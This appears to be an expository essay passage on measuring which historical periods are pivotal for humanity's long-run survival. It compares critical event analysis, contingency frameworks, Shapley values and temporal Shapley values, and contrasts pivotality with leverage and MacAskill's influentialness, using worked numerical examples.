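García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, define a critical event as one that is both contingent, meaning that it was not to be expected, and causally important for the outcome. They measure contingency by the percentage of possible cases in which the event doesn't happen. Causal importance depends on how close the event comes to being necessary for the outcome and how close it comes to being sufficient. A critical event must score well above 50 per cent on at least one of these and well above zero on both.

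Surviving each of the three centuries was fully necessary for surviving them all. If we measure sufficiency by the chance that humanity survives all three centuries given that it survives the one in question, we get 45, 81 and 45 per cent. All three survivals therefore count as causally important. But contingency is 50 per cent for surviving the second century and only 10 per cent for each of the others, so only the second has a good claim to be a critical event.

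This is close to the reasoning behind pivotality. Contingency describes the event that happened, so surviving the first century has a contingency of 10 per cent, while dying out in it would have had one of 90 per cent. The average contingency, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is twice p(1 − p). The variance a period resolves on arrival is therefore half its average contingency multiplied by the square of its stake.

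García-Montoya and Mahoney argue that an individually important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. The earlier example of 100 equally dangerous centuries, with an even chance of surviving them all, seems to be an exception. Surviving any one century is fully necessary for lasting survival and about 50 per cent sufficient, so it passes their test of importance, but its contingency is only 0.7 per cent. This history has no critical event and fits better with what they call a gradualist explanation, in which many small, unremarkable causes together produce a surprising result.

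### Whether it would have happened anyway

An event can be necessary for what followed and still make little difference, if something else would soon have had the same effect. Capoccia and Kelemen give the example of the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 1963 and 1964 that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national laws. The modern European legal system could not have developed without these principles. But the court had a lasting interest in establishing them and a steady supply of suitable cases, so it might well have made the same rulings later.

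Capoccia and Kelemen think the earlier and much less famous decision to include Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome was more critical. The article, which took effect with the treaty in 1958, allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it didn't foresee its effects. The article could easily have been left out, and it gave the court the flow of cases on which its later power depended.

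MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to put a number on "it would have happened anyway". They consider some feature of the world, such as a legal principle or human civilisation itself, and an event that helps to bring it about. Let v be the value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts, given that the event happens. Let Δv and ΔT be the changes the event makes to them, compared with "the salient alternative or status quo". Then

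significance = Δv / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T.

Multiplying the three gives Δv, the difference the event makes. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long it lasts. If the court's principles last for 100 years and would otherwise have arrived five years later, the rulings have a contingency of 0.05. (Both figures are invented.)

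In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a feature could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would be present only in the second and third periods without the event, but is present in all four with it. The event adds the first and fourth periods, worth 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is 4.5, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2, and their product is 9. When the results are uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues replace v and T with their expected values.

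In critical event analysis, "contingency" describes how unexpected an event was, but here it describes how far the result depended on the event. The two measures can still give the same values. Suppose the feature is humanity's existence after the third century, and we compare surviving each century with a typical draw for that century. Surviving the second century doubles the expected time that humanity will exist, so its contingency is 0.5. For the first and third centuries it is 0.1, and all three values match those from critical event analysis.

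The framework leaves the choice of alternative to the person using it. If we compare survival with extinction instead, the contingency of every century is 1, and each century again gets credit for the whole future. That does no harm when evaluating a single decision, which is the framework's main purpose, but it gives us no way to divide the credit among several periods.

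## Dividing credit among periods with Shapley values

The Shapley value divides a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds across every possible order of joining. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Its shares add up to the total, so it avoids the overcounting that comes with counterfactual differences.

Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, explains it with three people who earn 15 million Swiss francs as a team. Any one of them alone would have earned 4 million. A and B together would have earned 9 million, A and C 10 million, and B and C 11 million. What each person adds depends on who is already there:

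| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 15 million.

### The formula and its axioms

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, so the usual formula groups together all the orders in which the same people come before a given contributor j:

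Shapley value of j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [val(S and j) − val(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is a group that leaves j out, |S| is its size, and val(S) is what the group would achieve on its own. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before j. For A, this fraction is 1/3 when nobody comes before, 1/6 when only B does, 1/6 when only C does, and 1/3 when both do. Multiplying each fraction by what A adds in that case gives 4/3 + 5/6 + 6/6 + 4/3 = 4.5.

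Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies a short list of axioms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group achieves.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
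- Additivity: if we add two games together, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

Shapley needed only three axioms because his version of efficiency already covers contributors who add nothing, as the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows. For periods of history, symmetry is the axiom most open to dispute, because it doesn't account for the fixed order in which periods arrive.

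### Dividing an outcome and dividing its variance

Suppose humanity has survived all three centuries of the running example, where the chances of surviving them were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. To divide the credit, we still have to decide what replaces a century that is missing from a group. If extinction replaces it, only the group of all three centuries has any value, so each century gets one third of the credit. The dangerous second century then gets no more credit than either of the safer ones.

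If the replacement is a typical draw, the total to divide is the rise in the expected value of V from 0.405 to 1. The first century contributes 0.045 of this rise if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins last, with other amounts in between. Averaging over the six orders gives the three centuries 0.072, 0.452 and 0.072, or 12.0, 75.9 and 12.0 per cent of the total.

Both calculations divide an outcome that has already happened. The other use of the Shapley value divides the variance of V, which depends on all the ways history could have gone. This is closer to Hart's (2008) description of the value in *Shapley Value* as "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", because it doesn't depend on how things turned out.

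Statisticians developed this second use to find out which uncertain inputs matter most in a computer model, such as the river flow and the dyke height in a model of flooding. Owen worked it out in 2014 for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, studied inputs that depend on one another, and named the resulting shares Shapley effects. The value of a set of inputs is the variance it explains:

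val(S) = Var(E[V | S])

This is the variance of the forecast someone would make knowing only how the periods in S went. Someone who knew only how the second century went would forecast a V of either 0.81 or 0, depending on the result. The two results are equally likely, so the second century alone explains a variance of 0.25 × 0.81² = 0.164025.

| Centuries known | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| First | 0.018225 |
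| Second | 0.164025 |
| Third | 0.018225 |
| First and second | 0.200475 |
| First and third | 0.038475 |
| Second and third | 0.200475 |
| All three | 0.240975 |

The first century adds 0.018225 if it comes first (two orders), 0.03645 if it comes between the second and the third, 0.02025 if it comes between the third and the second, and 0.0405 if it comes last (two orders). The average is 0.029025. The same calculation for the other two centuries gives these shares:

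| Century | Shapley effect | Share | Pivotality (time order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.029025 | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| Second | 0.182925 | 75.9% | 75.6% |
| Third | 0.029025 | 12.0% | 16.8% |

The first and third centuries, which are equally dangerous, now get equal shares. The second century's share hardly changes, because it was already in the middle.

These are also the shares of credit for survival that we found with typical draws. The two calculations agree because only one history leads to V = 1, so the variance a set of centuries explains is always 0.405 times the rise in expected V from learning that those centuries went well. The calculations can disagree when more than one history leads to V = 1, as in the earlier example of two centuries that each had an even chance of establishing a settlement on another planet. If both succeed, the first gets all the credit in time order, but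 the second accounts for two thirds of the variance because it would have decided the outcome if the first had failed.

### Who gets the combined effects

The first and second centuries together explain 0.200475, which is 0.018225 more than the sum of what they explain separately. Statisticians call this excess an interaction. It arises because surviving the first century matters more if humanity also survives the second. Owen proved that when inputs are independent, the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Crediting the centuries in time order gives the whole interaction to the latest one involved.

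This explains the gap between the two sets of shares. Each of the safer centuries explains 7.6 per cent of the variance on its own and takes part in interactions that explain another 9.2 per cent. In time order, the first century gets credit for none of its interactions and the third gets credit for all of them, so their shares are 7.6 and 16.8 per cent. These two extremes are called Sobol' indices. The Shapley share always lies between them if the inputs are independent.

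The difference is greatest when periods affect the outcome only through their interaction. Suppose we toss two fair coins and V is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The forecast starts at 1/2 and stays there after the first toss, because the second coin has an even chance of matching the first. The second toss moves the forecast to 0 or 1. In time order, the first toss has a pivotality of zero and the second has a pivotality of 100 per cent.

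Shapley values give each toss half the credit. Neither toss explains any of the variance of 1/4 on its own, and together they explain all of it, so each adds 0 when it joins first and 1/4 when it joins second. This seems fairer in one way, since the result depends equally on both coins. But half is the wrong answer for the first toss if the question is when V was settled, because someone who watched that toss would have learned nothing about V.

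### Periods that carry information about one another

So far the centuries have been independent, and "how the third century goes" has meant whether humanity would survive that century if humanity got that far. That question has an answer even if humanity dies out in the first century. Suppose instead that each century leaves a one-word record of humanity's actual state at its end, "alive" or "extinct". The third record then determines V by itself, and once the second record is known, the first adds no information about V.

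| Century | Share using independent results | Share using records |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Second | 75.9% | 40.3% |
| Third | 12.0% | 57.1% |

The two columns cover the same dangers and the same possible histories, and differ only in how they describe each century. The time-ordered shares would be the same with either description, because an observer who reads the records in order would make the same forecasts.

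Owen and Prieur give a simpler example of the same effect. Their model has two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.8, and its output equals the first input. The second input gets credit for 32 per cent of the variance, although it has no influence on the output. They still favour Shapley values for dependent inputs, because an earlier method could give an input negative importance and often could not be applied. That is a good reason for an engineer deciding which measurements to take, but it is less persuasive for a historian who wants to know which century made the difference.

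The Shapley value treats two very different situations the same way. In the matching-coins game, each toss gets half the credit because the result can't be known without it. If one century settles a question and the next merely keeps things as they are, each century also gets half, because either is enough to reveal the answer. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a known limitation that Shapley effects don't distinguish interaction from dependence.

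### The temporal Shapley value

Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (2018), when they tried to measure how much each new algorithm had advanced its field. They begin with three problems and four algorithms, which are labelled here with letters instead of the paper's numbers. W and X appeared in 2015, Y in 2016 and Z in 2017.

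| Algorithm | Problems it solves | Loss if we remove it | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (2015) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X (2015) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y (2016) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z (2017) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If credit is measured by what is lost when an algorithm is removed, W, X and Y each get none, because the others can still solve both problems. The Shapley value gives all three some credit, but it gives Y the most, even though people could already solve both problems before Y. The temporal Shapley value averages only over orders in which older algorithms join before newer ones, so W and X get full credit and Y gets none.

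Two of the axioms have to change. The dummy axiom now refers only to groups that could have existed at some time, meaning groups that include everything from all earlier periods. Symmetry now applies only to contributors from the same period. Efficiency and additivity stay essentially the same. Kotthoff and colleagues prove that the temporal Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

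They also prove that it divides each period's credit among that period's contributors exactly as the ordinary Shapley value would. If every period has only one contributor, only one order is permitted, so there is nothing to average. Each contributor then gets the value of everything up to and including its own period, minus the value of everything before that period.

This is how pivotality works. The variance explained by the first t centuries is the variance of the running forecast M(t), so the t-th century's temporal Shapley value is

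Var(M(t)) − Var(M(t − 1)) = E[(M(t) − M(t − 1))²],

which is its resolved variance. For the three centuries, the differences are the familiar 0.018225, 0.18225 and 0.0405. Pivotality is therefore the temporal Shapley value of a game in which the players are periods and the prize is the variance of V.

We can use the same result to divide a century's pivotality among events within it. Suppose the second century's even odds come from two independent dangers, a war that humanity has a 0.625 chance of surviving and a pandemic that it has a 0.8 chance of surviving. If we treat them as belonging to the same period, the war gets 67.5 per cent of the century's resolved variance and the pandemic 32.5 per cent. These shares are 51 and 25 per cent of all the variance in V.

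Kotthoff and colleagues tried their measure on quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order. Quicksort picks one element, called the pivot, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, then repeats the process on each side. They ran eight versions of quicksort, which differ in how they choose the pivot, and an older method, insertion sort, on lists of up to 500,000 elements. The ranking by Shapley value was the same as the ranking by speed, and the newest version, which uses two pivots and dates from 2009, came first in both.

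A 1961 version that picks its pivot at random had the highest temporal Shapley value, because it improved most on what existed before. The 2009 version contributed less than the 1961 versions but more than the small refinements made in between.

They found the same pattern among programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems. In one category of an annual competition, dimetheus, a 2014 entry, had the highest Shapley value but ranked only ninth on the temporal measure. Much of its advantage over its rivals was on problems that some of the strongest early programs could already solve.

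### Time order or symmetry

Time order helped the oldest contributors in the quicksort results but the latest of the three centuries. Algorithms mostly duplicate one another's abilities, and the first to appear gets the credit for anything duplicated. The centuries depend on one another, so the last one gets the credit for any combined effect. Whether time order favours early or late contributors therefore depends on whether their contributions duplicate or depend on one another.

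The argument for time order is strongest where one period only carries on what an earlier one began. Frye and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, make this argument about explanations of machine-learning models. If one variable causes another and both carry the same information, they think it makes sense to give all the importance to the cause and none to the effect, which symmetry rules out. If a constitution adopted in one century is still in force in the next, the symmetric method would credit both centuries equally for its effects, even if nobody in the second century had a realistic chance to change it.

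Time-ordered shares are also less sensitive to arbitrary boundaries between periods. Sempere (2020) points out in *Shapley Values II* that Shapley shares can change when several contributors are merged into one. In the game where eleven players win a prize if the number of 1s they play is odd, and everyone plays at random, each player has a Shapley share of one eleventh. If we merge the first ten players into one, the eleventh player's share rises to one half. A century's share could likewise depend on whether historians divided the rest of history into decades or millennia. With time-ordered shares, merging neighbouring periods adds their shares together and doesn't change the others.

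The case for symmetry begins with combined effects. In an example from Sempere, a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity then sends out reminders. Suppose the clinics alone would get 30 per cent of people vaccinated, the reminders alone would achieve nothing, and both together get 35 per cent. If the clinics come first, crediting by time order gives the government 30 percentage points and the charity 5. If the reminders come first, the government gets all 35. The Shapley value gives the government 32.5 and the charity 2.5 in either order. It is hard to see why the order should affect how much each of them contributed.

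Time-ordered shares are also sensitive to small mistakes about the order. The war in the second century gets 60 per cent of the century's resolved variance if it comes just before the pandemic, and 75 per cent if it comes just after. The two dangers are independent, so nothing else about history has changed. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) similarly shows that adding a causal link of zero strength can change asymmetric shares, while symmetric shares are much less sensitive to errors in the model. It still suggests that asymmetric values may be preferable where causes follow a clear order in time.

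A compromise is to use only the parts of the order that we know. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Frye and colleagues' method allows this. If we know only that one factor came before the rest, we can put it first and average over all orders of the others. The temporal Shapley value does something similar when it treats the war and the pandemic as simultaneous. The order of historical periods is undisputed, but the order of events within them often isn't, so it makes sense to use time order between centuries and treat events within each century symmetrically.

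Whether to use time order or Shapley values depends on what we want to know. Pivotality measures when the long-run future gets settled, so it has to credit periods in time order. The first of two matching coins settles nothing, even though it is necessary. But somebody who uses pivotality to say that one century was more important than another should also check the Shapley effects, since the third century scores higher than the first only because it comes later.

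### Separating skill from luck

A century can be pivotal because of people's decisions or because of events that nobody controls, and pivotality doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have a similar problem. When a reward follows a long series of actions, they need to know which actions contributed to it and how much was due to luck.

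Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a test with 100 steps in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. The program's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward and later actions make no difference. A good method should give the final action no credit on the luck branch and give the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch.

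Their method starts with what actually happened and replaces some of the program's actions with those of a "baseline" policy. It then simulates the result, keeping the original luck wherever the program is in the same situation and takes the same action as before. The Shapley formula turns the differences between the actual and simulated rewards into a credit for each action. The method passed both parts of the test. Li, Lee and Bareinboim also trained programs with it. Several older methods did as well or better when the rewards contained no random noise, but theirs beat all of them when the noise was substantial.

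The credits still depend on the baseline. In another test, a program had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was random behaviour, nearly every step got similar credit, because one wrong move would have spoiled the sequence. When the baseline was a policy that could find its way but couldn't use keys or doors, the steps after the door got almost no credit. Shapley averaging therefore doesn't remove the earlier problem of choosing a replacement for a century.

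Within a single century, we could treat human choices and chance events as separate contributors. If the war in the second century depends entirely on choices and the pandemic entirely on chance, then by the earlier figures choices account for 51 per cent of the variance of V and chance for 25 per cent. Real wars and pandemics involve both, and nobody can rerun a century with the same luck and different decisions, so any such division would rest on a model of how choices and chance interact.

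### Crediting and deciding

Sempere became interested in Shapley values through the practical question of how altruists should share credit when they work together. He argued that they should maximise their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual impact. In his example, two donors who maximise counterfactual impact choose a joint project worth 15 units over two separate ones worth 10 each. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximise Shapley values choose the separate projects and do more good.

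The effect grows with the number of people. Suppose twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. If they maximised their counterfactual impact, they would all choose the joint project, because each would count the full 100. If they maximised their Shapley values, each would count only 5 from the joint project, so they would work alone and produce 200 in total. Sempere also gave an informal proof that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, the group gets the most for its money.

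Choosing by Shapley value can lead to a worse result when other people's decisions are already fixed. Suppose the first donor has irrevocably paid $1,000 towards the joint project. The second donor can now complete it, for a total of 15 units, or fund a separate project that produces only 10. Her Shapley share would be 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so comparing shares leads her to choose the separate project, which produces less. Defenders of Shapley values reply that this misapplies them. They treat a payment that nobody can take back as part of the circumstances, which leaves only one player, and the Shapley value for one player equals the counterfactual difference.

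A more serious objection is that Shapley values can reward redundant work. Suppose a job is worth 10 units, one person can do all of it, and a colleague is certain to do it anyway. A second person who joins in adds nothing but gets a Shapley value of 5, because they could have done the job alone. If their alternative is a different job worth 4, they maximise their Shapley value by duplicating the colleague's work, and the world gets 10 units instead of 14. The definition could again treat the colleague's decision as fixed, but then we are back to counterfactual reasoning.

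The most convincing reply is that giving credit and making decisions are different tasks. To decide what to do, people should compare the expected results of their options, including how others will respond. Shapley values can help afterwards, for example in sharing a reward or judging somebody's track record. (Sempere's 2020 post is more cautious, and shows that no method can have all the properties we might want, such as giving more credit to those who put in more effort.) The same distinction applies to periods, since neither a Shapley effect nor a pivotality measures what people's efforts would change.

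Careless counterfactual reasoning can be just as bad. Suppose three teams are considering developing a vaccine worth 8 units. Each would spend 2 units and have an independent 50 per cent chance of success.

| Teams that go ahead | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, it expects to add only 1 unit at a cost of 2, so no team tries to develop a vaccine. If each team instead goes by its Shapley value, which is an equal share of 7 units, or about 2.3, all three go ahead because this is more than the cost, even though the third adds less than it costs. The teams can do better than either rule by agreeing that only one or two of them will try.

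## Telling a decisive period from one where effort achieves most

People who want to improve the long-run future need to know a period's leverage, which is how much a unit of effort spent in the period raises the expected value of V. A period's pivotality alone doesn't determine its leverage.

Suppose a period can go either well or badly. It goes well with chance p, and its stake on arrival, w, is the gap in expected V between the two results. When the period begins, the expected value of V is

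(expected V if the period goes badly) + p × w.

If a unit of effort raises p by a small amount d, the expected value of V rises by d × w. Next to the earlier formula for resolved variance, this gives

variance resolved, seen on arrival = p(1 − p) × w²

leverage = d × w.

People confuse leverage with variance because both depend on the stake. Doubling the stake doubles the leverage and quadruples the variance. Variance also depends on p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the result is, while leverage also depends on d, which measures how far effort can shift the result.

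For the three centuries of the running example, with survival chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, one percentage point of added safety has these values:

| Century | Variance resolved, on arrival | Value of one point, on arrival | Pivotality | Value of one point, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.018225 | 0.0045 | 7.6% | 0.0045 |
| Second | 0.2025 | 0.009 | 75.6% | 0.0081 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.01 | 16.8% | 0.0045 |

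Measured on arrival in each century, a point is worth most in the third, although that century resolves less than half as much variance as the second. No danger follows the third century, so any safety added then is permanent. Seen from the start, a point in the third century helps only if humanity gets that far, which has a chance of 0.45. Its value drops to 0.0045, the same as in the first century. The first and third centuries have equal leverage from this viewpoint, although the third is more than twice as pivotal as the first.

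### What a unit of effort buys

Reducing risk by one percentage point takes time or money. One point is a tenth of the risk in the first and third centuries but a fiftieth of the risk in the second, where removing it may take much less effort. The ranking of the centuries therefore depends on how much a unit of effort reduces the risk in each. The table gives the value on arrival under three simple assumptions.

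| Century | Effort adds one percentage point | Effort removes a tenth of the risk | Effort raises the odds of survival by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 |
| Second | 0.0090 | 0.0450 | 0.0214 |
| Third | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 |

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying out. Raising these odds by a tenth increases a 50 per cent chance of survival to 52.4 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to 90.8 per cent.

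Under the last two assumptions, the second century ranks first by a wide margin. The assumption that effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk might fit a vaccine that stops one pandemic in ten, however many there are. The assumption that effort shifts the odds might fit a political campaign, which changes the result most often when the two sides are evenly matched. No general rule determines which assumption is right, so estimating leverage requires knowledge of the particular danger.

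### An asteroid and a cheap precaution

Imagine two centuries, after which humanity is safe for good. In the first there is a 1 per cent risk of a deadly engineered virus, which a modest monitoring programme would eliminate. In the second an asteroid has an even chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and nobody can deflect it. (We treat the impact as unsettled until the asteroid arrives, as it would be in a description that covers only events on Earth.)

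The asteroid's century has a pivotality of 99 per cent, but its leverage is zero because d is zero for every kind of effort. All the leverage in this history is in the virus's century, which has a pivotality of only 1 per cent. The monitoring programme raises the chance of lasting survival by half a percentage point.

Real asteroids show that leverage can change while the underlying danger stays the same. By MacAskill's figures, the risk of a major collision would be about one in a hundred million per year without any effort to prevent it. People in 1600 didn't know about the risk and couldn't have reduced it. Astronomers have since found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 per cent of those larger than 1 kilometre, and there are several possible ways to deflect one. The underlying danger was tiny throughout, so it made no century very pivotal. But people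 gained leverage over it once they could look for asteroids, and that leverage presumably fell once they had found most of the big ones.

### Shares and amounts

Because pivotality is a share of the total long-run uncertainty and leverage is an absolute amount, a change that raises the value of the whole future can multiply leverage while barely changing pivotality.

Suppose the value of the future is the number of centuries humanity survives, counting from the present one. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, getting through this one is worth 10 centuries on average, so one percentage point of added safety this century is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is instead 10 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one, as on the Time of Perils view, getting through this century is worth 1,000 centuries on average, and one percentage point is worth 10.

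The leverage of a percentage point is 100 times as high in the second case. This century's pivotality, however, is 10 per cent in the first case and about 9 per cent in the second. Later centuries have much more to lose in the safer future, so the total variance rises along with the variance this century resolves. (Pivotality does show the difference if we compare neighbours. This century is 1.1 times as pivotal as the next in the first case, and about 100 times in the second.)

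The calculation agrees with MacAskill's point about the Time of Perils view. If the risk will stay high indefinitely, humanity can't expect a long future, and much of the reason for reducing the present risk disappears. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes the corresponding positive point that an action targeting a near-term danger can have an expected value proportional to humanity's entire long-term potential.

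### Opportunities that nobody is likely to take

The probabilities in the tree reflect how people are likely to behave, so an excellent opportunity adds very little to pivotality if almost nobody would take it.

In the three-century example, people in the first century might be able to build shelters for use in the second. Humanity's chance of surviving the second century would then be 0.7 with shelters and 0.3 without them. If there is an even chance that people will build them, the overall chance of surviving the second century is still 0.5. The decision about shelters then accounts for 12 per cent of the variance of V, which raises the first century's pivotality from 7.6 to 19.7 per cent. If there is only a one in a thousand chance that anyone will build them, the decision accounts for about 0.06 per cent of the variance.

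Making sure that the shelters get built raises the chance of lasting survival by 32 percentage points in the neglected case, compared with 16 when they had an even chance of being built anyway. Neglect therefore doubles the leverage of someone who could do this, even though it cuts the share of variance resolved to less than a hundredth of what it was.

The research group Convergence Analysis lists neglect among the main factors that could change "leverage over the future". Leverage could fall as the population grows or as more people come to care about future generations, because others would already be doing the most useful work. It could rise again if the movements concerned with the long-run future collapsed. The list also includes knowledge and "windows of opportunity", the periods when people can usefully work on a problem. For example, a determined group in 2020 had a far better chance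 of influencing how the world uses quantum computers than a similar group in the sixteenth century, before the window for that work had opened.

The chance to influence a decisive period can also end before the period begins. Only people in the first century can build the shelters that protect people in the second. Even on the Value Lock-In view, where almost everything depends on one short event, MacAskill allows that earlier times could be very influential if people then could prevent extinction or shape the values of those who would be alive at the lock-in. Pivotality measures what gets settled during a period, so it can't identify the best time to prepare.

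### Choices, chance and outsiders

To find how much of a period's variance comes from choices, we can divide the period into steps, label each step as a choice or a chance event, and add up the variance resolved under each label. This works for the same reason that the variances resolved in each decade add up to the variance resolved over the century.

Suppose the danger in the second century is a confrontation between two powers. Their leaders are equally likely to choose caution, which gives humanity a 0.8 chance of surviving, or brinkmanship, which gives it a 0.2 chance. The expected value of V is 0.45 when the century begins. It rises to 0.72 if the leaders choose caution and falls to 0.18 if they choose brinkmanship, a change of 0.27 either way. The outcome then depends on luck, and V becomes 0.9 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't.

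| Step | Variance resolved, on arrival | Share of the century's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders choose | 0.27² = 0.0729 | 36% |
| Luck decides | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.1296 | 64% |
| Total | 0.2025 | 100% |

For the leaders, choosing caution over brinkmanship is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. An outsider who could make caution one percentage point more likely would add 0.0054. An outsider with no influence on the leaders would add nothing, even though more than a third of the century's variance comes from human choices. The month that brought Hitler to power was similar, since about a dozen men made the decisions.

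The variance due to choices is only a rough guide to what people in general can influence, because a choice might belong to one person or to millions, and rivals might cancel out any attempt to change it. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in a rural part of the Central African Republic, who couldn't use today's opportunities to protect the long-run future even if they were the best in history. He suggests measuring influence for a particular person at a particular time, which would show who should receive resources as well as when.

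Influence also requires some idea of whether an action will help or harm. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*, the economist Philip Trammell said that the path of history at a hinge has to be very sensitive to what people do, but also predictable, so "it can't be a butterfly effect thing". If an action will move humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but nobody can tell whether up or down, it adds nothing on average. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of picking the right direction raises the chance of survival by 2 points on average, and someone with an 80 per cent chance raises it by 6.

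Rapid technological change may push pivotality and leverage in opposite directions. It could make a century more pivotal by bringing more dangerous inventions within reach. But MacAskill points out that it also makes long-term plans unreliable, because planners can't foresee the technology that will affect their projects. In a stable world, long-term projects would be easier to run and probably more neglected than other work, since most people care mainly about their own lifetimes.

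### MacAskill's influentialness

MacAskill's influentialness is close to leverage but has some special conditions. It is the expected good a unit of resources can do when someone spends it directly at a given time. He first defined it by comparison in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, where one time is more influential than another if we would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living in the first time than to one living in the second, assuming both care about the long-run future and have to spend it on direct work. To compare distant centuries, he used a megajoule of stored energy as a working unit, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future. He acknowledged that he was "bundling two different ideas", how pivotal a moment is and how much people can do about it.

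The later chapter places the concept within a model by Trammell. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied how much philanthropists should spend now and how much they should invest for later. As MacAskill describes the basic model, the expected good done at a given time depends on three things: how much a philanthropist spends, how quickly the returns diminish, and a *scale factor* for how good the opportunities are. In the form that economists usually use for diminishing returns, this is

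expected good = scale factor × x^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where x is the amount spent and η (eta) sets how quickly the returns diminish. If η is 0, doubling the spending doubles the good. If η is 0.5, it takes four times the spending to do twice the good. MacAskill's influentialness is the scale factor.

Because returns diminish, philanthropists shouldn't necessarily spend everything at the most influential time. Suppose one time has twice the scale factor of another, and money earns no interest between them. If η is 0.5, the best plan is to spend 80 per cent at the more influential time and 20 per cent at the other.

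MacAskill points out that influentialness depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. He imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to. That person was highly influential in MacAskill's sense, even though they changed nothing. Pivotality, by contrast, depends on how likely the person was to act.

Influentialness also depends on what people know, so the hunter-gatherer who is unaware that the future depends on them doesn't count as influential. Later people may know more than we do, but the calculation uses our probabilities.

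MacAskill's example of valuing information depends on these two features. A unit of resources is worth 0.6 if we use it, because we have a 60 per cent chance of using it correctly, and 0.8 if a future person with an 80 per cent chance uses it. We should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass the resources on, which means handing them over would be worthwhile even if up to a quarter of them were lost on the way.

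The example probably understates the value of knowledge, because it assumes that wrong choices are useless but not harmful. If the wrong use did as much harm as the right one did good, the resources would be worth 0.2 if we used them and 0.6 if the future person did. That person would be three times as influential as we are, instead of a third more influential.

The same method applies when opportunities may get better or worse. Suppose our best use of some resources is worth 1, and a future person's best use of them will be worth either 2 or 0.5. If the two are equally likely, the future use is worth 1.25 on average, so we should pass the resources on. If the chance of 2 is only 10 per cent, the average is 0.65, and we should spend them ourselves.

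Finally, influentialness excludes investment. If saving counted, early generations would nearly always rank as more influential than later ones, because they could invest their money and leave a larger sum to whichever generation was best placed to use it.

### Why a decisive time may be a time to save

At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns on spending didn't diminish, the present would have to be about 17,000 times as influential as the world in 200 years for spending today to do more good than investing the money and spending it then. If returns diminish with η at 0.5, the figure is about 130. It is even lower if doing good becomes more expensive as the world gets richer. MacAskill calculates that if investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, their share of that economy rises sevenfold in 200 years.

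These calculations assume that the money survives and that later trustees spend it well. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues about a man who left a fund for his descendants to receive in a thousand years. His children sued, and a judge let them have the money. Trammell thinks that foundations and religious institutions have lasted better than family trusts, but there are few examples.

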